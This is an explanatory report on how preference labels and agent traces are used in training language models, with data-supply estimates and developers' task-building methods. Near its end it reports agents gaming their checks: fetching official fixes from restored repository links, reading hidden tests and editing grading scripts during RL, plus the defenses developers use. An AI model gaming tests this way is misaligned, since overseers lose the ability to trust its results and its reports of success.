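# Human preference data and distilled agent traces as substitutes for web text in training frontier AI models

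## What training data does, and what might replace web text

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. To train one, a developer runs a very large amount of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually changes them to improve the predictions. Most of that text has come from the public web, including encyclopaedia articles, forum threads, manuals, news and program code. This supply is finite, and it has gaps because much of what people now ask models to produce, such as a tactful answer or a repaired program, appears on the web only as a finished product, if it appears at all. Developers have therefore looked for other material, and their reports repeatedly describe two sources: people's judgements of which of two model outputs is better, and recorded runs of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry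 out tasks.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. The developer cuts text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next, at each of trillions of positions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models.

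Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which adds later training stages to the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops. The base model could already supply the fact, and the later stages changed how the model presented it.

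Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mixture of data. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe the chip maker NVIDIA's 500-billion-token mixture for coding agents. About 41% is pull requests (proposed changes to a program, with the discussion around them), 20% is whole code repositories, 20% is replayed pretraining data and 10% is agent traces. The rest is edit histories, logs and long documents. They favor a separate stage because pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and because whole repositories are much longer than the short passages used in pretraining. The two stages are not sharply separated, though. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex reports including agent traces in pretraining itself, in the same message format that it recommends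 for later training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same prediction task but uses example answers or agent runs as the text. Developers usually apply loss masking, so the model sees the user's question as context but isn't trained to predict it. People wrote most of the early examples. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 recipe used about 10,000 SFT examples, mainly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mainly written by other models.

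In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies, instead of finished text, tasks and a way to score attempts at them. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between RL from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and RL with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code because answers can be checked against a correct one.

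The amount of data differs greatly between training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion for extending the length of text the model can handle. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training (SFT and RL together), under 1% of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper gives 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for everything between pretraining and post-training, and 37.5 billion for post-training, so midtraining can be a small or a large share of the training data.

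Token counts like these can understate the later stages of training, because in RL the model generates text that wasn't in any dataset. Computing time is arguably a better measure for those stages. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU hours of RL, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert expects that share to keep growing.

### A preference pair and what a developer does with it

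Lambert gives an example of two outputs that are easy to judge. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Output A opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow, Gleaming scales in water's glow" and follows the rule throughout. Output B opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule with its first word. The training record contains the prompt and both outputs, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected.

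OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote both poems in this pair, but the prompt for B did not include the rule. The rule, not a person, determined which poem was chosen. Records of human judgments have the same format. Some developers have asked labellers to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to A or B for training. "Chosen" means only that an output was the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

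To get from such records to something a computer can optimise, developers use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each output a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

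Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

The reward model, which computes r, is a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the goldfish poem with the g's one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the poem one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the parameters more. Once fitted, the reward model can score outputs that nobody has judged, which RL requires because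 the language model keeps producing new ones. RL then shifts the language model towards outputs that score highly. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO uses the same sigmoid formula but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of the output's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the frozen copy.

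A single score loses information. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the fitted scores are equal, as they would be if nobody had a preference. Scores also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and Lambert notes that measured preferences may well be inconsistent in this way. DeepSeek has dropped the single-score reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the language model itself judges attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations to train it to do so.

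### An agent trace, part by part

An agent trace is the full record of one run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines it as a series of rounds, each with a thought, an action and its result. The trace below is invented and much shorter than a real one. It involves a bug in a program that prints monthly reports.

| Part | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
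| Instructions | A description of the available tools, and a bug report: the March report stops at 30 March | The scaffold (the software around the model) and the person who reported the bug |
| Reasoning | The list of days probably ends one short; find the code that builds it | Agent |
| Tool call | Search the repository for "last_day" | Agent |
| Tool response | report.py, line 41: `range(1, last_day)` | Environment |
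| Reasoning | In Python, `range` stops before its second number; confirm with a test | Agent |
| Tool call | Write a test that expects 31 days for March, and run it | Agent |
| Tool response | One test failed: expected 31, got 30 | Environment |
| Tool call | Change line 41 to `range(1, last_day + 1)` and run all tests | Agent |
| Tool response | 25 tests passed | Environment |
| Final message | A short account of the cause and the change | Agent |

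Other formats divide the record in much the same way. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) treats a trace as alternating actions and observations, and Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* adds details such as token counts and cost for each step. The real agent runs that Bouzenia and Pradel examined were longer, and most failed. Their 120 bug-fixing runs totaled 2,822 rounds, about 24 each, and they drew the sample to match an average success rate of roughly 27%.

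The division between agent and environment determines what a model learns from a trace. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual SFT arrangement, in which the model sees everything so far at each turn and learns to produce the agent's next reasoning and action. The invented trace would yield four such examples, one for each time the agent acted or reported. The model learns to imitate all the agent's steps, including foolish detours, so the paper argues that a correct final patch is not enough to make a trace worth training on. Singhal and colleagues mask the environment's lines, so the model reads the test output but isn't trained to predict it. Because tool responses are often long (whole files, pages of test logs), a collection of traces can contain many more tokens than the model learns to write.

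### Distillation, and whose trace it is

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. Probabilities give the student more information than text does, because they include the teacher's estimate for every possible token at each position instead of just one token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student learns from mistakes it actually makes.

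A trace may come from another developer's model. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that training on a teacher's text doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, which makes this possible. The student may then gain abilities that the other developer paid to develop, including what the teacher learned from the web text it was trained on.

When the teacher is the developer's own model, the developer can also use its output probabilities. The teacher need not be larger than the student. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, each by SFT and then RL, and then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one general model. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* finds that teachers in such pipelines are usually the same size as the student. Anything the specialists can teach beyond what is in the shared base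 model comes from their fine-tuning data and from the scoring of their attempts in RL. Credit for a gain therefore belongs partly to the tasks and the verifiers (the tests, programs or models that decide whether an attempt succeeded).

A developer can also record a person doing the job, with keystrokes and commands in place of tool calls. Training on that record is imitation but not distillation, because there is no teacher model. This is the only one of the three cases in which the actions themselves are new human data.

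### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that preference data or agent traces can substitute for web text can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

If another kind of data could literally substitute for web text, a developer could replace a trillion tokens of web text with a trillion tokens of that data and get an equally good model. To show this, an experimenter would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, with that swap as the only difference, and test them on facts and languages as well as code. There would also have to be enough of the new data. The trace corpus in Singhal and colleagues' mixture has over a million runs and about 39 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of one percent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its larger model. Preference pairs seem even less likely to replace web text, because each pair adds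 only a single comparison to two whole texts.

A weaker form of substitution would be reaching the same ability with less web text. Testing for this requires training several models on different amounts of web text, with and without the new data, to measure how much web text the new data replaces. A gain at one amount is not enough evidence, because more training of any kind might have produced it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their midtraining with using the same number of tokens for longer pretraining or SFT. They also cite Kimi-Dev, a coding model that needed far fewer SFT tokens after midtraining to reach the same agent performance, but this reduced the need for fine-tuning data, not web text. Where a teacher model wrote the traces, the web text used to train the teacher also counts, at least if the question is how much text the whole industry needs rather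 than how much one developer needs.

The remaining possibility is that the new data adds an ability that web text does not give. Traces plausibly do this. Singhal and colleagues include them because ordinary software records lack multi-step tool use and recovery from failure. But it is hard to tell a new ability from one the model already had. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. If so, the goldfish pair would teach GPT-4.5 nothing about poems. Lambert thinks this view is probably right for light post-training and probably wrong for the compute-heavy kind now used at the frontier.

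A common test is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Singhal and colleagues take a rise in pass@3 and pass@8 as a sign that midtraining widened the range of tasks the model can solve, beyond making it more reliable. This inference is weak when k is so small. If the chance of solving a task rises from 5% to 30% per attempt, pass@3 on that task rises from 14% to 66%, even though the model could already solve it. Good evidence that new data added an ability would be that it lets a model solve tasks that a model trained on web text fails in hundreds of attempts and still fails after training on more web text.

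## Calculations of how much text is left and how much signal the substitutes carry

How badly developers need a substitute for web text depends on how much of it they have left. In June 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). Epoch AI forecast that, if trends continued, a single model's training set would grow to the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028.

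### How the forecast works

The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to get an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page, and counted four bytes per token. These numbers give about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

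Much of that text is too poor to help a model. From other researchers' filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. They then multiplied the result by between two and five, because a model can usefully read the same text several times. With middle values of 20% for quality and three for repetition, 510 trillion tokens become about 100 trillion usable ones, which are each counted roughly three times to reach the headline number of about 300 trillion effective tokens.

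Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, training sets would grow from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a second projection, in which limits on computing power slow the growth from about 2030.

The date also depends on how developers divide computing power between model size and data. For a given training budget, the best model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At five times the 20-token ratio, the forecast moves from 2028 to 2027, and at 100 times it moves to 2025. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about ten times that ratio.

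Forecasts of when text will run out depend heavily on how quality is judged. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated books and papers, which raised the group's estimate of good text fivefold. Other researchers also found that models could be trained on the same text more than once with little loss.

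### Whether the text has run out

As of late 2026, text has not run out, at least for developers that publish their numbers. The corpus for *DeepSeek-V4* has more than 32 trillion tokens, and the larger model trained on 33 trillion, or about one pass through the corpus on average. Microsoft (2026) reports 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1, from public and licensed human-written sources. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, which other tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) would count as more than 15 trillion, so comparisons between developers are rough. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is 11% of Epoch AI's effective stock and about a third of the distinct usable text.

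Training sets have also grown more slowly than forecast. At the forecast rate of 2.4 times a year, a training set of 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 would have grown to about 90 trillion by now. Disclosed sizes slightly more than doubled in two years, from 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024 to 33 trillion for DeepSeek in 2026. At that pace, they would reach 300 trillion around 2032. An undated Epoch AI page on dataset trends gives a historical rate of 3.7 times a year, which is even faster than the forecast rate. However, some developers keep their training set sizes secret, which is why Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their trend. A secret training set could be much larger than the published ones.

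Token totals can also overstate how much human writing a developer has used. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes about 10 trillion synthetic (model-written) pretraining tokens in a mixture that is otherwise mostly web text. Some new web pages are also machine-generated, and DeepSeek filters out those generated in bulk to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of variety that can follow from training on model output.

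Shortages are more plausible for particular kinds of text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe raw text as abundant but say that the available collections of mathematics, code and text in less-used languages are often far smaller than developers have the computing power to use.

It would be hard to get more human text on the scale of the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each contain about a quadrillion tokens, but using them would seriously violate users' privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Hiring writers would cost too much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

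### Getting more from the same text

The allowance for repetition in Epoch AI's estimate comes from experiments that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises them, about four passes over a text are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and they end at 40. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

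effective tokens = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to the experiments. If R\* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7U tokens of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that too much rereading does harm, which the 2023 formula does not account for. After enough passes, a model fits the details of its training text too closely, and its predictions on new text get worse. Larger models reach this point sooner. The team therefore added to the formula a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. To compare the two formulas, they used each to choose a model for 500 million distinct tokens and the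 same computing budget, then trained both models. The 2023 formula led to 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.3. The new formula led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 17.7.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that R\* falls as models and datasets grow. By its extrapolation, four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should make fewer. Putting DeepSeek's larger model and its 33 trillion tokens into the paper's fitted formula gives an R\* of about 0.15, so endless rereading would add the equivalent of only 15% more text. The exact figure is unreliable because the paper's largest experiments used 600 million parameters and 30 billion distinct tokens, about a thousandth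 of DeepSeek's text. But if rereading does add so little at this scale, the effective stock is closer to 100 trillion tokens than to 300 trillion, and training sets growing at the recent pace would match it by about 2029.

A developer with spare computing power can also get more out of the text it already has. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, results got worse when the models had too many parameters or made too many passes over the text. The researchers prevented this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling the parameters towards zero. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the results of combining these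 methods, extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. In a more practical test on mathematical text, averaging the predictions of several models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the default method on 73 billion.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a smaller gain by also training models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, at budgets of 200 to 400 million tokens. Neither team tested these methods on trillions of tokens. Still, the methods reduce the need for web text without any preference pairs or agent traces, so experiments that attribute such a saving to new data should compare it with the result of putting the same effort into the old data.

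### The information in a preference label

Preference data is small even by these standards, and token counts make it look larger than it is. A bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the single comparison in a preference pair carries at most one bit. Labelling errors reduce this. If a label matches the true preference with probability q, and errors are independent of each other and of which output is better, it carries at most

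1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

At an illustrative match rate of 75%, each label carries about 0.19 bit, so a million labels carry about 189,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes.

| Label matches true preference | Most information per label | A million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 kilobytes |
| 60% | 0.03 bit | 4 kilobytes |
| 75% | 0.19 bit | 24 kilobytes |
| 90% | 0.53 bit | 66 kilobytes |
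| 100% | 1 bit | 125 kilobytes |

One label at 75% accuracy carries as much information as six or seven at 60%. Labels that the model could already have predicted carry less than the table shows. Other forms of judgement can carry more. An answer on an eight-point scale can carry up to three bits, and reducing it to A or B discards up to two of them. The calculation also leaves out the text of the two outputs, which adds information if a person or a stronger model wrote it.

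A page of web text carries far more information than a preference label. Kim and colleagues' small models had a prediction loss of about 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits, per token. At that loss, a 500-token page contains about 2,500 bits that the model could not predict, as much as some 13,000 labels at 75%. But much of that information is names and chance wording that will never be useful again, while every label bears on something the developer wants to change.

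A few kilobytes can change a model's behavior considerably if the model already has the skill. The labels only need to select among things the model can do, and 20 bits are enough to pick one item out of a million. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures the information this selection takes as the length of the shortest program that, given a model, reaches a certain score on a task. The program may contain compressed training examples, small changes to the model's parameters or a prompt, but standard software libraries don't count towards its length. No method can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper limits. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and for some of them 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

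Base models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance, whereas models that had already gone through post-training needed far shorter ones. A million preference labels at 75% carry about 24 kilobytes of information, well short of a megabyte. This fits the usual order of training, in which SFT first makes the wanted behaviour easy to reach and preference data then adjusts it. Carrying so little information also makes preference labels a poor way to teach facts, since 24 kilobytes of plain text is only about 6,000 tokens.

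### The size of trace collections

Agent traces contain much more text per record, but the 39.4 billion tokens in Singhal and colleagues' trace collection are about 0.013% of the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are in the whole stock.

Models could write far more text than the trace collection contains. According to press reports cited by Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 125 billion tokens. The trace collection equals less than eight hours of that output. But a useful trace also needs a task, software to run it in and usually a way to check the result, and a developer can't get those just by letting a model write for longer.

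### Whether distillation can add knowledge

Even an unlimited supply of traces would not help much if a student could learn only what its teacher already knew. The argument that it can't has three premises:

1. The student learns only from text that the teacher wrote.
2. That text depends only on the teacher's parameters and on the random choices it makes while writing.
3. The teacher's parameters contain no information about the world except what was in its training data.

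Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A teacher model's text therefore contains no more information about the world than its parameters do, and its parameters contain no more than its training data did. A developer may gain a great deal by copying a teacher model with more knowledge, but the industry as a whole would gain no knowledge beyond the text the teacher was trained on.

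If the premises are true, so is this conclusion about information. It doesn't establish a conclusion about ability, because a model can make poor use of the information it contains. The rules of arithmetic determine the product of any two numbers, yet a person may still learn from worked multiplications. Kim and colleagues found that distilling a model into a student of the same size and design lowered the prediction loss. They also distilled eight models into one student, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them. The original web text was the same in each case, so the students had made better use of it.

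Rewriting the same material has diminishing returns. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrase web documents up to 16 times each. The benefit levelled off as they added paraphrases, and they extrapolate that the method would stop working for student models with 7 billion or more parameters. A stronger paraphrasing model might do better, since theirs was much smaller than those students.

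The second premise is false for agent traces. The teacher's text also depends on the prompt, which may be a bug report from someone who has seen a program fail, and on what happens when the agent acts. In the invented trace about the March report, the line "expected 31, got 30" came from running the program. Even with that line masked, the student learns to produce the agent's next action, which depended on it, so information from outside the teacher can reach the student.

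A verifier adds information by selecting which attempts to keep. If a teacher solves a task in one attempt out of eight and the developer keeps only the successful run, the selection adds up to three bits about which approach works (log₂ 8 = 3). If the teacher always succeeds, it adds nothing. Three bits is a small amount of information, but it concerns exactly the choices the teacher gets wrong. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without human games in its training. The rules of each game determined who had won. In 2024 they considered model-written data promising for mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easy, and were less sure about ordinary language.

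How much of this information is new to the industry depends on the tasks. When an agent works on a public repository, the files it opens are web text that the teacher model may have been trained on. The results of its test runs are not on the web, and private codebases and customers' unsolved problems provide more information that no model has been trained on. Outside information can also be wrong. If a bad patch passes a faulty test, the student model learns to imitate the run that produced the patch.

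## How developers say they produce preference data and agent traces

The amount of outside information in a trace depends on how the developer builds the task and checks the attempt. The information in a preference label likewise depends on who judged and by what standard. Outsiders learn about these methods mostly from technical reports. The detailed reports come mainly from developers, many of them Chinese, that release their models for download. Companies with closed models generally publish less.

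### Collecting comparisons from people

OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Few people sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so OpenAI's labellers wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT was running on OpenAI's public test page, most prompts came from its users, who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on their data. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered personal details out of the training prompts.

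For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six preference pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking contain overlapping information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one such ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate judgements could carry. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together. OpenAI solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

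The judges were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test. Their instructions had to settle how to handle harmful requests. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when collecting preference data, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations of the finished model.

Two labellers agreed on the better answer 72.6% of the time. If each independently matches the true preference with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so q is about 84%. The earlier formula for noisy labels then gives at most about 0.36 bit per comparison. The true figure may be lower, because labellers who share a bias agree on wrong answers more often than independent labellers would.

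OpenAI then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for RL. The newly trained model can then write the next answers to be ranked, and the cycle repeats. Meta did this on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, labellers more often called the difference between answers negligible or said they were unsure. Each later label probably carried less information, but had the advantage of covering the kind of answer the current model wrote.

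### Rubrics and AI judges

In several recent reports, a language model does much of the comparing. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the company's strongest in-house models write several answers to each request. A judge model trained for the purpose then compares every pair of answers, using a checklist that includes factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. Alibaba uses the resulting ranking to prepare fine-tuning data. People influence the ranking through the checklist and whatever data trained the judge.

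A checklist of this kind is often called a rubric. It may cover a whole category of tasks or a single prompt, and it replaces one broad question (which answer is better?) with several narrow ones (does the answer give the date?), which makes a verdict easier to repeat and check. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 rank its own answers to creative and open-ended prompts using rubrics. These included general principles, rules against gaming the judgement, and criteria that Moonshot's data team had written for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot first trained the model to judge on a mixture of open and in-house preference data. It then kept refining the judge on tasks with checkable answers, expecting the improvement to carry over to subjective questions. It may not always carry over, since a judge that is reliable about arithmetic can still favour long-winded prose.

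Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combines three kinds of score in *GLM-5* (2026):

- Fixed rules are precise, but they cover only what a rule can express.
- Outcome reward models are efficient and give consistent scores, but the model in training can learn superficial patterns that raise them.
- Generative reward models are language models that write an evaluation, which can include reasons as well as a score. Zhipu considers them harder to exploit but less consistent.

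Zhipu also includes answers by human experts at this stage, as examples of style and quality, because it observed that models trained only on model-written answers drift towards verbose and formulaic prose. It developed some of its mathematics and science problems with outside annotation companies. Much of the human work Zhipu describes is writing problems and good answers rather than choosing between two answers.

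### Building tasks for agents

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, divides an agent task into three parts: a description, an environment in which the code runs, and a verifier. The verifier contains two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken program and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass after the repair, which catches repairs that break something else. In the invented example of the March report, a test that expects 31 days would be fail-to-pass, and the program's 24 older tests would be pass-to-pass.

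The usual raw material is GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, where a pull request often contains a reported problem, a fix and new tests. Alibaba's pipeline separates these parts. An agent then installs the program and its dependencies in a container, an isolated software package that runs the same way on any machine, and writes a script that must distinguish the broken version from the fixed one. Agents sometimes take shortcuts and write scripts that don't properly test the fix, so Alibaba filters those out. It uses another agent to remove ambiguous tasks and tests that don't match the task description. Kuaishou similarly warns that careless construction lets through environments that never run the intended tests.

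Alibaba also creates its own bugs by using a model or a fixed rule to damage code in repositories that already run. A bug qualifies only if existing tests fail and then pass again once Alibaba undoes the change. Alibaba then generates a bug report and withholds the test files that trigger the bug, so the agent can't work backwards from them.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on tasks from real GitHub issues. *IQuest-Q1* (October 2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes building tasks from code repositories, using selected traces and pretraining documents as guides.

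| Model | Where the coding tasks come from | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Real issues and pull requests | Over 10,000 |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Real GitHub issues | Over 100,000 |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Bugs inserted into working repositories | About 800,000 |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Repositories, with traces and documents as guides | Over 1 million |

These counts are a poor measure of how much a model can learn, because a program can insert thousands of similar bugs into the same few repositories. But they do show that runnable tasks are much scarcer than written records of software work. For *GLM-5*, Zhipu collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, or about 160 billion tokens, and used them as text in midtraining. It had about one runnable environment for every thousand pairs. The 160 billion tokens are web text, rearranged so that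 each issue appears with its pull request and the relevant files, and they contain no agent runs.

Zhipu also makes tasks from ordinary web pages. For command-line work, an agent reads a technical page, invents a task based on it and revises the task until it passes an automatic check. For search, Zhipu gathered more than two million web pages, had a model extract the people, places and other things they mention, and generated questions that require following several connections between them. It dropped any question that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight attempts. These tasks can teach an agent to search, which the pages themselves don't demonstrate, but Zhipu could not have made them without the pages, so to that extent producing traces still depends on web text.

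Developers also select tasks by difficulty. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which built coding environments used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, first ran the base model on each task and removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. Zhipu looked for mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

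*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this selection. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). Under simplifying assumptions, the average squared size of the adjustment that RL makes to the model is roughly proportional to this variance, so it is largest at a success rate of 50%, falls to about a fifth of its maximum at 5%, and is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds. A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the developer has to keep making harder ones.

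### Running the teacher and choosing what to keep

Alibaba produced traces for midtraining by running a teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has six times as many parameters as the student, on its tasks. It used six scaffolds, including the open-source OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that training on traces from one scaffold had limited benefit in others. IQuest Research goes further and uses several versions of the same scaffolds, because each update to a product can change its tools and instructions.

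Some runs pass their tests by cheating. An agent can find the official repair in a project's version history, read the hidden tests, or edit the script that grades it. Alibaba deleted the links from its local repositories to GitHub, but during RL its agents learned to restore them and fetch the repair. IQuest Research says in *IQuest-Q1* that before each run it removes files and history that reveal the solution. It blocks suspicious commands during the run, and afterwards audits the trace with fixed rules and an AI judge. It also checks that the verifier accepts the reference solution and rejects an attempt that changes nothing.

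Developers filter out weak runs as well as dishonest ones. Alibaba discards runs that failed, ended without a proper stop signal or contained malformed tool calls. Zhipu keeps some mistakes but masks them, so the student learns only the correction. In RL, Zhipu also excludes runs where the environment crashed, because penalising the agent for a software fault would teach it nothing useful.

The developer must then write out the trace in a format the student can train on. Products express the same tool call in different ways, and a model that has seen only one may fail with the others. IQuest Research reports that its model made 35 errors in one long task by using the wrong tool names and parameters. An agent built on the model examined 6,054 tool calls and traced the failures to training data that was mostly in a single format and included some calls that didn't match their tools' definitions.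 After human experts approved the plan, the agent cleaned the records and added other formats, and the corrective training run used 2.35 billion tokens. These conventions are specific to products, some of them only months old, so web text would be a poor place to learn them.

### Live websites, simulated tools and recorded work

Code suits this procedure because a container can closely reproduce a program and its tests. For travel booking or customer service, a developer has to use the real system, simulate it or record people at work.

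*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team produced agent traces on real websites. GPT-4 wrote tasks for popular sites, and two Llama models attempted them. A task like a hotel search has no test suite, so a model broke each task into constraints, such as the city and the dates. Two other models then judged which constraints the agent had met, and the team kept only training examples on which both judges agreed. Of 150,000 runs, about 16,000 met every constraint.

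Keeping only the successful runs would have discarded nearly nine in ten. The team instead cut each run at the point where it had met the most constraints, which left about 65,000 with a usable opening segment. If an agent had stopped too early, the team rewrote the task to require only what the agent had achieved. Some runs failed because the task was impossible or the site blocked automated visitors, so those failures did not reflect the agent's ability.

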